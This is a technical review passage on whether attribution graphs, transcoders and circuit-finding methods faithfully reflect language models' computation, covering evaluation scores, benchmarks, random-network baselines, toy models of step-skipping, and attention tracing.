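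The scores also don't always improve when other measures of quality do. In the joint account by several research groups, Lindsey and colleagues describe fine-tuning transcoders for GPT-2 so that the whole replacement model would predict more like the original. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability. Fine-tuning reduced the divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Similarly, adding a direct linear connection from a transcoder's input to its output lowered reconstruction error but usually did not raise the replacement score.

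In the experiments by Zhuo and colleagues, the CLT with the largest reconstruction error had the second-highest replacement score. It also had 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the best CLT, and more active features give influence more paths that avoid the error nodes. A replacement score therefore means little without the number of active features.

### Disturbing the original model

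Ameisen and colleagues ran three broader experiments on the 18-layer model to see whether it responds as the graphs predict.

In the first test, the researchers ablated every active feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's influence in the graph predicted the size of this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activity. This supports using influence for pruning and shows that the longer paths in a graph carry real information.

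In the second experiment, the researchers again ablated each feature, but this time measured the relative change in the activity of later features. They compared these changes with the ablated feature's influence on each later feature in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, averaged 0.72 over 20 prompts. Few pairs of features had a strong influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse.

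That is a good result for a method that nobody had trained to predict interventions. But the comparison ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, and a ranking can be right even when the sizes of the effects are wrong. The setup also guarantees some of the agreement. The researchers froze attention patterns in the original model and fixed the MLP outputs over the layers where they intervened, so a direct effect on a feature within that range has to match the graph.

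The third experiment comes closest to testing mechanistic faithfulness as a whole. The researchers applied the same small disturbance to the original model and the local replacement model at one token position, then compared the resulting changes layer by layer. Some disturbances were random vectors, some pointed in the direction that a feature detects, and some imitated a change in an earlier feature. The last kind is probably the most realistic.

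One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, meaning an angle of about 37 degrees between them, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If two changes have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the normalised squared error is exactly 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. So after one layer, the replacement model's response is typically about the right size but points only roughly in the right direction.

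The errors compound over later layers. The direction gets gradually worse, and the size can become badly wrong. Ameisen's team suspect the cause is the frozen normalisation divisors, which the original model recalculates after a disturbance. PLTs had broadly similar results, though their error was smaller after one layer and built up slightly faster over several.

CLTs with more features did slightly worse on this test, although they had lower reconstruction errors and higher replacement and completeness scores. Anyone who chose a CLT by those three measures alone would therefore pick one that responds a little less like the original model.

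Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the Jacobians of single MLP layers in open models with those of the transcoders that imitate them. A Jacobian is a matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. On Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two matrices was only about 0.3. Almost all of that similarity came from transcoder features that closely match one of the model's own neurons, and the other features alone reached about 0.05.

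A transcoder can have a modest reconstruction error and a poor Jacobian because it is trained to match the layer's outputs, not its slopes. In the earlier example of a layer that doubles its input and a CLT that adds 2, the slopes are 2 and 1 even where the outputs are close. The 0.3 doesn't contradict the 0.8 that Ameisen's team measured, because it covers every direction in which the input could change, including many that real text may seldom use, and comes from different models and from per-layer transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured only these slopes, not the effects of larger interventions. Even so, 0.3 is low for something meant to stand in for the layer's computation.

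### What the steering experiments in case studies can show

Most readers meet attribution graphs in case studies, where the evidence for their faithfulness looks much better. Researchers steer a group of features, and the model's answer changes as expected from the graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features in a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento", which confirmed a specific prediction about the original model's output.

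Such experiments are coarse, for reasons that Ameisen and colleagues give. The researchers usually steer a whole supernode, so the result doesn't show that each feature in it has the role assigned to it. They mainly check whether later activity goes up or down. As in the acronym example, they use the range of layers with the largest effect, which favours a positive result. They often have to push features to a negative multiple of their normal activity because setting them to zero changes too little. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism.

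Some of the expected effects are also nearly guaranteed by the way researchers intervene. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes the answer. If researchers suppress A, B will almost certainly fall, so it is more informative to measure whether C and the answer's probability fall too. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's actual output as their most important evidence. They also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of steering, which removes one way to fit the explanation to the results.

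Haiku's addition of 36 + 59 shows the limits of this evidence. The graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the result. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The first digit stayed the same, and the last digit changed to 8, as it would for 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. These results support the claim that the model handles the last digit separately, but not a precise account of how it computes that digit. An ideal graph would predict the effect of changing any feature, in any layer, on any other.

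Case studies are also a selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. This informal estimate measures how often the researchers learned something, not how often the graphs were faithful, because researchers can be satisfied by a wrong graph or unable to read an accurate one. Failures are also hard to interpret. In about half of the poems they studied, the researchers found features for a rhyming word before the model had begun the line. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the CLT may have lacked features for the planned words.

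### The circuit score

Researchers who study circuits usually evaluate an explanation by removing everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. The resulting number is often called faithfulness in the literature, and here the circuit score:

circuit score = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

In this formula, m measures the behaviour, usually as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. M is the whole model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than an empty one, and a score of 1 means it reproduces the full behaviour.

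For the earlier prompt "The Colosseum is in", let m be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". We ablate components by setting them to their average activity over many texts. Suppose m is 5 for the whole model, 1 with everything ablated, and 4 with only the circuit intact. The circuit score is then (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75.

Now suppose we overwrite the same components with their activity on "The Louvre is in". The parts outside the circuit now push towards "Paris". The fully overwritten model answers the Louvre question, so m(∅) might be −5. With the circuit intact, m might be 0, so changing only the ablation gives the same circuit in the same model a score of (0 + 5) / (5 + 5) = 0.50.

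Researchers also have to decide whether to overwrite components or the connections between them, and whether to do so at every token position. Miller and colleagues examined such choices in 2024 and, according to Ameisen and colleagues, found that existing faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation. Two circuits' scores are therefore comparable only if researchers used the same ablation method for both.

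The score can also exceed 1. If the circuit leaves out a component that normally suppresses "Rome", m(C) could rise to 7, and with average ablation the score would be 1.5. Such a circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the model does, so it describes the model less accurately than a circuit that scores 1.

Circuits small enough for people to read may score low. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points this out for the circuits that Marks and colleagues built from SAE features. The ones the team interpreted had a circuit score of 0.21 under average ablation, so these circuits accounted for about a fifth of the behaviour.

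### A benchmark for circuits, and its current leader

One track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) compares methods for finding circuits under a common setup. According to *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026), the track has 12 combinations of task and model, using four models that range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks include simple arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

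Each prompt comes with a counterfactual version that has a different answer. A method ranks the model's components, or the connections between them, by importance. The benchmark then keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%, overwrites the rest with values from the counterfactual prompt, and scores the resulting circuit at each size. The main result, called CPR, is the area under the curve of these scores. A ranking whose circuits matched the model at every size would get about 1.

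Matryoshka attribution was at the top of the benchmark's leaderboard when its paper appeared in September 2026. It learns the ranking by trial and correction:

1. Every component starts with the same importance score.
2. At each training step, the method picks a random number k and turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
3. It blends each component's own output with the counterfactual value according to its weight, so that a component with a weight of 0.9 is nearly intact.
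4. It measures how strongly the model still prefers the right answer, and adjusts all the scores to strengthen that preference.

Because k changes at every step, the scores have to work for small and large circuits at once, and each smaller circuit is contained in the larger ones. Earlier methods of this type needed a separate training run for each circuit size. In a comparison by Arora and colleagues, they used about 50 times as much compute.

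The method averaged 5.6 on the leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Both scores are well above 1, and on average the winning circuits prefer the right answer several times as strongly as the whole model does. This is expected, because the method trains on that preference. The result suggests that the method is very good at separating components that support an answer from those that oppose it, but it is not evidence that the circuits behave like the model.

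Arora and colleagues acknowledge that very high scores at some circuit sizes can hide low ones at others. They also note that large circuits dominate the area under the curve, since half of the horizontal axis lies between 50% and 100% of the model. A random ranking gains about 0.25 from that half because the circuit eventually includes everything. They therefore propose a second measure, compactness, which counts how often the circuit still ranks the right answer higher and gives small circuits much more weight. Compactness can't exceed 1, but it checks only which answer ranks higher, so a circuit could score well even if its confidence differed greatly from the model's.

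MIB evaluates a ranking of model components over a whole task, and its standard units are attention heads, entire MLP blocks and the connections between them. An attribution graph instead explains one prompt with transcoder features, so a method's place on the MIB leaderboard is weak evidence of how faithful attribution graphs are.

### Random networks as a control

All of these scores need a baseline. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis, which found brain activity related to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

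*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. Its simplest demonstration uses BERT, a language model from 2018, with random parameters, so the network had learned nothing. When it processed 300 sentences from film reviews, many of its internal directions still correlated significantly (at the usual 5% level) with whether a review was positive. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, also predicted the sentiment with some success.

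A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. The probe's result is harder to rule out with a correction because its accuracy really is above chance. A random network scrambles its input but still passes on information about which words a sentence contains, so a classifier trained on its activations can tell "wonderful" from "awful" even though the network has learned nothing.

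SAEs are open to the same objection. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, trained SAEs on randomly initialised transformers and found apparently interpretable features. Some of the structure people recognise in such features must therefore come from the text or from the SAE's training, so a feature with a sensible label is weak evidence that the model learned the concept.

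The proposed remedy is to run the same method on a network with the same architecture but random parameters, and count only what the trained network shows beyond that. For probes, this control eliminated some false discoveries and considerably shrank the remaining effects. Researchers can also randomise a single block of the network, randomly rotate its representations or use a checkpoint from early in training. Each variant tests a different claim. For example, comparing the trained network with an early checkpoint can show whether a mechanism developed later in training.

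Ameisen and colleagues compared their CLT graphs with graphs built from PLTs and from neurons, but all of them came from the same trained model, so the comparisons don't show how high a replacement score a CLT would reach on a network with no mechanism to find. A fully random language model would be a poor control for the case studies, since it gives no sensible answers to explain. Randomising one block at a time would be more informative. If researchers retrained the CLT on the altered model and the graph still supported the same explanation of what the randomised blocks do, that explanation could not have come from anything those blocks had learned.

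## Can a replacement model reach the right output by the wrong steps?

Nobody knows exactly how a language model computes its answers, so when a graph and an experiment disagree, it is hard to tell what the transcoder got wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a toy model with a mechanism they chose, training a transcoder on its activations, and comparing what the transcoder learned with that mechanism.

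### A feature for one repeated input

Olah's toy model takes a list of numbers and computes the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

For an input of −0.4, one neuron gives 0 and the other gives 0.4, so the output is 0.4. In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly these two neurons for each number.

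Olah then made a single input, p, reappear throughout the data, so that it accounted for 5% of the examples. It has 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The toy model still handled every number separately, but the transcoder now had an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

p × ReLU(s × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

Here s and b are constants set by training. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is 3 for p and usually much smaller for other inputs, so the feature can be active on p and almost nothing else. It outputs a multiple of p, and the correct output for p is p itself, since the absolute value of 1 is 1. Olah calls this a "datapoint feature". The transcoder's features for the three separate numbers had also changed and no longer responded to p.

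The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. The faithful solution has three active features on p, but a single datapoint feature can replace all three. Because the penalty roughly counts active features, this replacement lowers the transcoder's loss by about two features' worth every time p appears. The reduction would rarely occur if p were not repeated, and it would disappear entirely if there were no sparsity penalty. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determined whether datapoint features formed.

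Small changes to p can reveal the problem, but reconstruction error on p can't, because the output there is right. If s is 2 and b is 5, the datapoint feature's activity on p is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1, which gives the correct output of 1 in all three places. If we lower the first number to 0.9, the toy model outputs 0.9, 1 and 1. The datapoint feature's activity falls to 2 × 2.9 − 5 = 0.8, so on its own it outputs 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. An attribution graph for p would contain the same mistake, with all three inputs contributing to each output.

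A feature like this might be accurate in a real language model, because language models probably memorise some texts and a faithful transcoder should have features for those texts. We can call the feature an error here only because we know that the toy model doesn't treat p specially.

### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The difference shows up in the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each input. For the three nonzero numbers in p, the toy model's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The datapoint feature's Jacobian has a 2 in all nine places.

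Olah therefore tried "Jacobian matching", which adds a further penalty to the transcoder's training:

‖J(MLP) − J(TC)‖² = the sum of the squared differences between all entries

In the example, three entries differ by 1 and six differ by 2, so the penalty is 3 × 1 + 6 × 4 = 27.

Computing this in full would be extremely expensive for a language model. If the residual stream has 4,096 numbers, the Jacobian of one MLP layer has almost 17 million entries for every token. But there is a cheap estimate, which multiplies both matrices by a random vector v and compares the results:

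average over v of K × ‖J(MLP)v − J(TC)v‖²

The constant K depends on how v is chosen, and is 1 if each entry of v is +1 or −1 at random. In the example, the squared difference is 75 in the two of eight possible cases where all three signs agree, and 11 in the other six. The average is (2 × 75 + 6 × 11) / 8 = 27, as before. Training takes many steps, so using a new random vector at each step gives the right penalty on average without calculating the full matrix.

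In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the three numbers still differed slightly from the true ones.

However, a transcoder can satisfy the new penalty without becoming more faithful. Olah observed features with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but have steep slopes. For example, ReLU(100x − 99.9) has an activity of 0.1 at x = 1 but a slope of 100. Such a feature can correct the Jacobian while adding little to the output or to a penalty on total activity. The tanh penalty reduces this problem because it comes closer to counting active features. Research on adversarial attacks has a similar problem, known as gradient masking.

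A perfect match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's may not be desirable. If the model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help to represent other concepts, Olah expects the model's Jacobian to have one large component for the active concept and nine small ones left over from the others. A transcoder that matched all ten would copy the side effects of superposition along with the mechanism. This makes the similarity of 0.3 that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured in Gemma 3 4B harder to judge, because even an ideal transcoder might score below 1. Olah describes these results as very preliminary.

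### Two steps collapsed into one

Cross-layer transcoders can go wrong in a further way, by skipping a step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a toy model that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, so there are 16 possible inputs. The toy model has two MLP layers and no attention. Its first layer has four neurons:

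e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Its second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are 1 while b and d are −1, then e and g are both 1 and i is 1, so the expression is true. If we change d to 1, e is still 1 but g is not, and i falls to 0.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was active. Eight first-layer features produced the entire output. Four of them each activate on one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and write the intermediate values and the final answer at once. The other four activate when one of the XORs is false and cancel the unwanted values. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Per-layer transcoders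 trained on the same toy model kept both steps, and their second-layer features read only e, f, g and h.

A feature made by hand shows how a single step can be enough:

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

This is 1 when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Four such features, one for each true case, would give the right value of i for every input without computing either XOR.

The toy model and the lookup table respond differently if we set e to 0 after the first layer on the same input. In the toy model, i becomes ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 and the answer changes to false, but in the lookup table i stays at 1 because it never depended on e. A graph drawn from the CLT would connect the inputs directly to the answer, without showing that e mattered in the toy model.

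Olah notes that matching the model after every layer should limit how far a transcoder diverges from it. This CLT did match the toy model after both layers, but a CLT doesn't have to calculate the second layer's output from the first layer's. In the earlier sorting example, it would be like a program that writes down the correct list after every step but works out each list from the original one. So matching every layer is a weaker safeguard for CLTs than for PLTs.

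### Why extra output vectors cost so little

The sparsity penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's output vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the joined vector has length √N, so writing to nine layers instead of one only triples its length.

Tanh makes the increase smaller still. Suppose a feature's activity times the constant c is 1. If the feature writes to one layer, its penalty is tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, in units of λ. If it also writes to a second layer, the penalty rises by about 0.13, to tanh(√2) ≈ 0.89. A separate second-layer feature would add another 0.76, about six times as much. In CLTs that simply fix the number of active features, like those of Zhuo and colleagues, the extra output vector adds no penalty.

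One objection is that lookup tables grow quickly. To check that ten pairs of inputs all differ, a two-step network like this one needs 21 neurons, while a table needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 features, one for every combination that makes the expression true. Lange and colleagues accept that such shortcuts may be infeasible for more complicated computations. But at most one of those 1,024 features would be active at a time, so the sparsity penalty does little to discourage the table. The limit is the total number of features, which researchers keep increasing to reduce error.

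CLTs are meant to collapse layers, which is reasonable when the layers only strengthen the same information. Lange and colleagues distinguish this from a calculation in which a later layer turns an intermediate result into something new. They propose telling the two apart by blocking the path from the earlier layer to the later one in the original model. The behaviour should survive if the layers only reinforce each other, but break, as it does in the Boolean model, if the later layer needs the intermediate result.

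### Signs of step-skipping in language models

If CLTs skip steps that the language model performs, their early features should account for an unusually large share of the computation. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 Small, with about 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The PLTs had similar numbers in every layer, even though the researchers trained all their layers together, as they did for the CLT.

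The pattern is less clear in a larger model. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, and in one of them training determined how 360 active features were divided among 36 layers, where an even split would be ten per layer. The number peaked at about 14 in layer 16, and from layer 5 to layer 27 it mostly followed how difficult each layer was to reconstruct. But layer 3 also had nearly 14, more than its low error would suggest, and the last layer had fewer than one on average. Like Lange's team, Zhuo and colleagues explain the early excess by the fact that training does little to discourage features from writing to later layers. They add that early features partly reconstruct the output of the last layers. Their result is consistent with some step-skipping, but not with the whole computation collapsing into the first layer.

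Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on a few dozen prompts, using an existing CLT and existing PLTs. They added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, layer by layer. In the PLT graphs, the total grew roughly in proportion to depth. In the CLT graphs, nearly all of it came from the first two layers. But even a perfectly faithful CLT would shift some credit to early layers, because it represents a repeated concept where it first appears. The two sets of transcoders also came from different training projects, so cross-layer writing may not be the only cause of the difference.

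Shabalin and Piotrowski found another indirect sign in two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any of the model's own neurons, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. In per-layer transcoders, the features that resemble neurons account for nearly all of the match with the model's Jacobian, so they suspect that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But they did not measure the CLTs' Jacobians, and a feature that accurately summarised the work of several layers might not resemble any single neuron.

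### One licence, two explanations

The MIT licence, a standard software licence that appears word for word in many code repositories, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Lange and colleagues asked how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" and got two incompatible answers.

In the PLT graph, the prediction of "sell" comes largely from general knowledge of language. One group of features promotes forms of the word "sell", and another responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Together they make "sell" almost certain. A few direct connections from the words of the licence may represent memorisation that corrects what the general features predict.

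The CLT graph also has a feature for "sell" and one that is active on the commas in this particular list. But both connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which identify individual words or are active on nearly everything. A reader of this graph would conclude that the model had memorised the text.

The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features in the CLT graph. They had some evidence that these features matter beyond the licence. The features were active at the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Negative steering of the features changed the model's answer from "sell" to "selling". In a made-up licence, the same intervention shifted the predictions to words such as "publishing" and "printing".

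So the verb features do affect the model, and a graph that leaves them out is probably incomplete. That doesn't settle which explanation of the memorised text is right. As Lange and colleagues acknowledge, the model might use a shallow lookup here, in which case the CLT would be accurate and the PLTs would have added steps that don't exist. A direction can also steer the model's grammar even if the model doesn't normally use it to reach "sell". And one missing feature might be a gap in this CLT that other CLTs would not share.

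Olah's toy model suggests that the CLT may have learned a datapoint feature here, because the licence is repeated text and the CLT was trained to be sparse. The feature for the commas might reflect memorisation of the licence by the model or only by the transcoder, and the two graphs don't show which.

### The hidden exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark

Step-skipping can also make a graph better in some respects. In the earlier example "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the CLT collapses the PLT graph's chain of Copenhagen features into layer 1. According to Ameisen and colleagues, this saves space and also leaves fewer places where the path can be interrupted. If a PLT lacks just one feature in a long chain, an error node takes its place, and the researcher can't trace the path any further back.

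But the PLT graph also contains an interaction that the CLT graph lacks. Copenhagen features promote Denmark features in a later layer, which promote Copenhagen features in a still later layer, so the two concepts strengthen each other in alternation. The CLT graph shows only the effect of Copenhagen on Denmark.

Ameisen and colleagues call the CLT unfaithful here only to the extent that the original model also contains this exchange. The PLTs also only approximate the original model, so their graph is evidence that the exchange happens there but doesn't prove it.

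### Does it matter if the answers are right?

Some researchers care about unfaithfulness only when it leads to wrong predictions about how a model will behave on new inputs. On this view, the lookup table in the Boolean model is harmless as long as it gives the right answer. The 16 training inputs already cover every combination of 1 and −1, so a better test would use other numbers. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, for example, e is 2 and the Boolean model outputs i = 1, but the four hand-made lookup features all output 0. So at least this version of the lookup table can fail on inputs other than 1 and −1.

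Lange and colleagues hold that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, because two programs can produce the same output for every input and still work differently, as the two sorting programs do.

The right standard depends on what the explanation is for. Correct predictions may be enough for someone who only wants to know when a model will fail. Someone who wants to know whether a model worked out an answer or recalled it also needs the intermediate steps to be right, since both routes can end in the same answer. Even correct prediction is hard to check for a language model, because nobody can test every input on which a shortcut might fail.

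### Changing the penalty or the transcoder

The most direct remedy is to penalize each output vector separately. The penalty for writing to N layers would then be about N times the penalty for writing to one, instead of √N times. A researcher who tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers. The lengths of the output vectors also varied more, which made it harder to set the constant inside the tanh. The trial was informal and did not test whether the features were faithful.

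Lange and colleagues also suggest letting each feature write only to nearby layers, for instance the next five. In a model with 80 layers, this would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would take much less compute. Shortcuts across nearby layers would still be possible, but a feature could no longer write directly from the beginning of the model to the end.

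A more radical option is to replace features with something closer to what an MLP layer does. A transcoder feature always writes in the same direction, so if 50 features are active, small changes to the input can move the transcoder's output in at most 50 directions. The layer it imitates can respond in many more. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, use units that each apply a whole matrix to the residual stream:

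output = Σₜ φ(eₜ·x − bₜ) × UₜVₜx

The function φ determines whether unit t is active and how strongly, much as in a transcoder. The matrix UₜVₜ then transforms the stream x, so the unit's output depends on what the stream contains. The researchers hoped this would avoid lookup-table features, such as the one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They suspect the model adds numbers more efficiently, by transforming a geometric representation of them.

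On the 18-layer model, these mixtures matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders with the same number of active units. The transcoders' match appeared to get worse as they grew, while the mixtures' match was more stable. In the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures had lower error than transcoders that had the same number of active units and were trained with 1,024 times as much computation.

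Counting active units understates the complexity of the mixtures, however. In the Haiku experiments, each unit's matrix could act along 32 to 512 independent directions, so there is far more to understand in one active unit than in one transcoder feature. The units also have no fixed output direction, so the researchers had to combine them with SAE features and attach them to the edges of a graph. Some units performed recognisable operations, but many edges depended on units that selected words such as "is" or "Assistant" and whose purpose was unclear.

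Smaller changes to training have helped less. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a Jacobian similarity of 0.225 for an ordinary transcoder with 32 active features. Three methods that pull features towards the model's own neurons raised it only to 0.230–0.238. Doubling the number of active features made graphs larger but raised the similarity to 0.276, as we would expect if the number of available directions is part of the problem.

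*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead trains PLTs and CLTs to reproduce the model's final predictions. It evaluates them when they read the original model's residual stream, when they read a stream that contains the errors of earlier replacements, and when they replace one layer at a time. A perfectly faithful replacement would give similar results in all three evaluations, so a large gap suggests that the replacement is unfaithful, but similar results are only weak evidence that it is faithful. The CLT for the Boolean model reproduces both layers exactly on all 16 inputs, so it would pass all three evaluations on those inputs even though it skips a step.

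## What parts of the computation do attribution graphs leave out?

An attribution graph could omit the step that decided the answer even if every edge in the graph were accurate. Some omissions result from design choices, such as freezing attention patterns, and others come from the features. Ameisen and colleagues published examples of prompts on which their graphs failed, and researchers have since made progress on some of these cases.

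### Why the model attends where it does

One prompt describes happy visits to Aunt Sally and breaks off just after a second "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". In the graph, strong edges run from "Sally" features at the first mention of the name to "say Sally" features and the output. The graph shows that the model output "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why it copied that word instead of another.

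Researchers had already explained this behaviour in small models through induction heads, which are attention heads that attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. The graph treats the attention pattern as a constant, so it omits how these heads locate that earlier occurrence. Ameisen's team concede that their method could be seen as a step backwards here.

The gap matters more when the mechanism is hard to guess. The team asked Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and Haiku chose B. The graph traces this choice to the token "B" and to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but omits the step in which the model picked out 1945. The researchers manually found three features that are active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features matter. They found many other prompts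 where frozen attention made the graphs "essentially useless". Because they chose case studies in which attention wasn't central, the published cases make this problem look rarer than it is.

### Pairs of query and key features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, offered a remedy. When an attention head moves information to a position, that position supplies a query and each position it can draw on supplies a key. The head computes a score for each key:

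score = x_q · W x_k

Here x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two positions and W is a matrix belonging to the head. If SAEs describe both streams as sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

contribution of a pair = a_i × b_j × (d_i · W d_j)

where a_i and b_j are the strengths of the query and key features and d_i and d_j are their directions. Further terms involve the SAEs' constant vectors and errors.

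Suppose a query feature for aunts and uncles has a strength of 2 at the second "Aunt", and a key feature for names of aunts and uncles has a strength of 3 at "Sally". If the head's weight between their directions is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score. If a pair of more general name features adds 2, the total is 5.

On the real prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that the model copies "Sally" in two steps. First, heads at "Sally" attend to the title before the name and copy over the information that this is an aunt's name. Then heads at the second "Aunt" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys of the most relevant 3% to 10% of heads, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They did not study the effect of word order, which would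 matter if the text mentioned several aunts.

For the question about the war, the relevant heads always respond to "correct answer" features in the keys, and respond more strongly when the query contains features for needing a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C, and report that the results support the mechanism. But they couldn't trace how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs that came from the question.

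Attribution graphs also add up the effects of all attention heads, so they don't show which head carried an edge. In one example, this left out the whole explanation for the model's answers. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, features on "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, with only small differences that don't explain why the answers differ. The answers differ because one set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another set does when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first works out the right colour and then compares it with the one in the question.

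To find such cases, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much of each edge passes through each head:

head's share = a_s × a_t × (v_t · O_h V_h v_s) × attention_h

The first two factors are the strengths of the source and target features. The third is the head's fixed effect from the source feature's direction to the target feature's direction, and the fourth is the head's attention weight between the two positions.

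This calculation is impractical for transcoder graphs, where an edge can span many layers. In a model with ten heads per layer, a signal can pass through any one head or skip them all at each layer, which gives 11⁵, or about 161,000, routes across five layers. The researchers therefore used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one. However, edges through MLP layers are then no longer linear, and that linearity was the main reason for using transcoders. The resulting attributions may hold only very close to the original prompt.

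A single head's score can also involve many pairs of features, 10,000 if 100 features are active at each of the two positions. Explaining that score doesn't fully explain the attention a position gets, because a function called softmax turns the scores at all positions into weights that add up to 1. If "Sally" scores 5 and the only other candidate scores 2, "Sally" gets about 95% of the attention. If the other also scores 5, each gets half, although the explanation of the score for "Sally" hasn't changed. The researchers can inspect the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find which competing positions matter.

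Another approach is to simplify attention itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections have no effect. In the retrained model, 90% of the attribution came from 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original. This makes the retrained model easier to interpret, but an explanation of it may not apply to the original GPT-2.

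One method replaces attention layers without retraining the model. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, which imitates an attention layer with many more, simpler heads. Each head writes in a single direction, and only a few are active on any token. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined Lorsa with transcoders, and users can now draw graphs with attention nodes for Qwen3-1.7B. However, Lorsa's heads don't simply copy the original heads' rules for where to attend. A graph could therefore show what caused Lorsa to attend to a word when something else caused the original model to attend to it.

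### How a harmful request changes the answer

Query-key attribution has helped explain a safety-related behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a November study of 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

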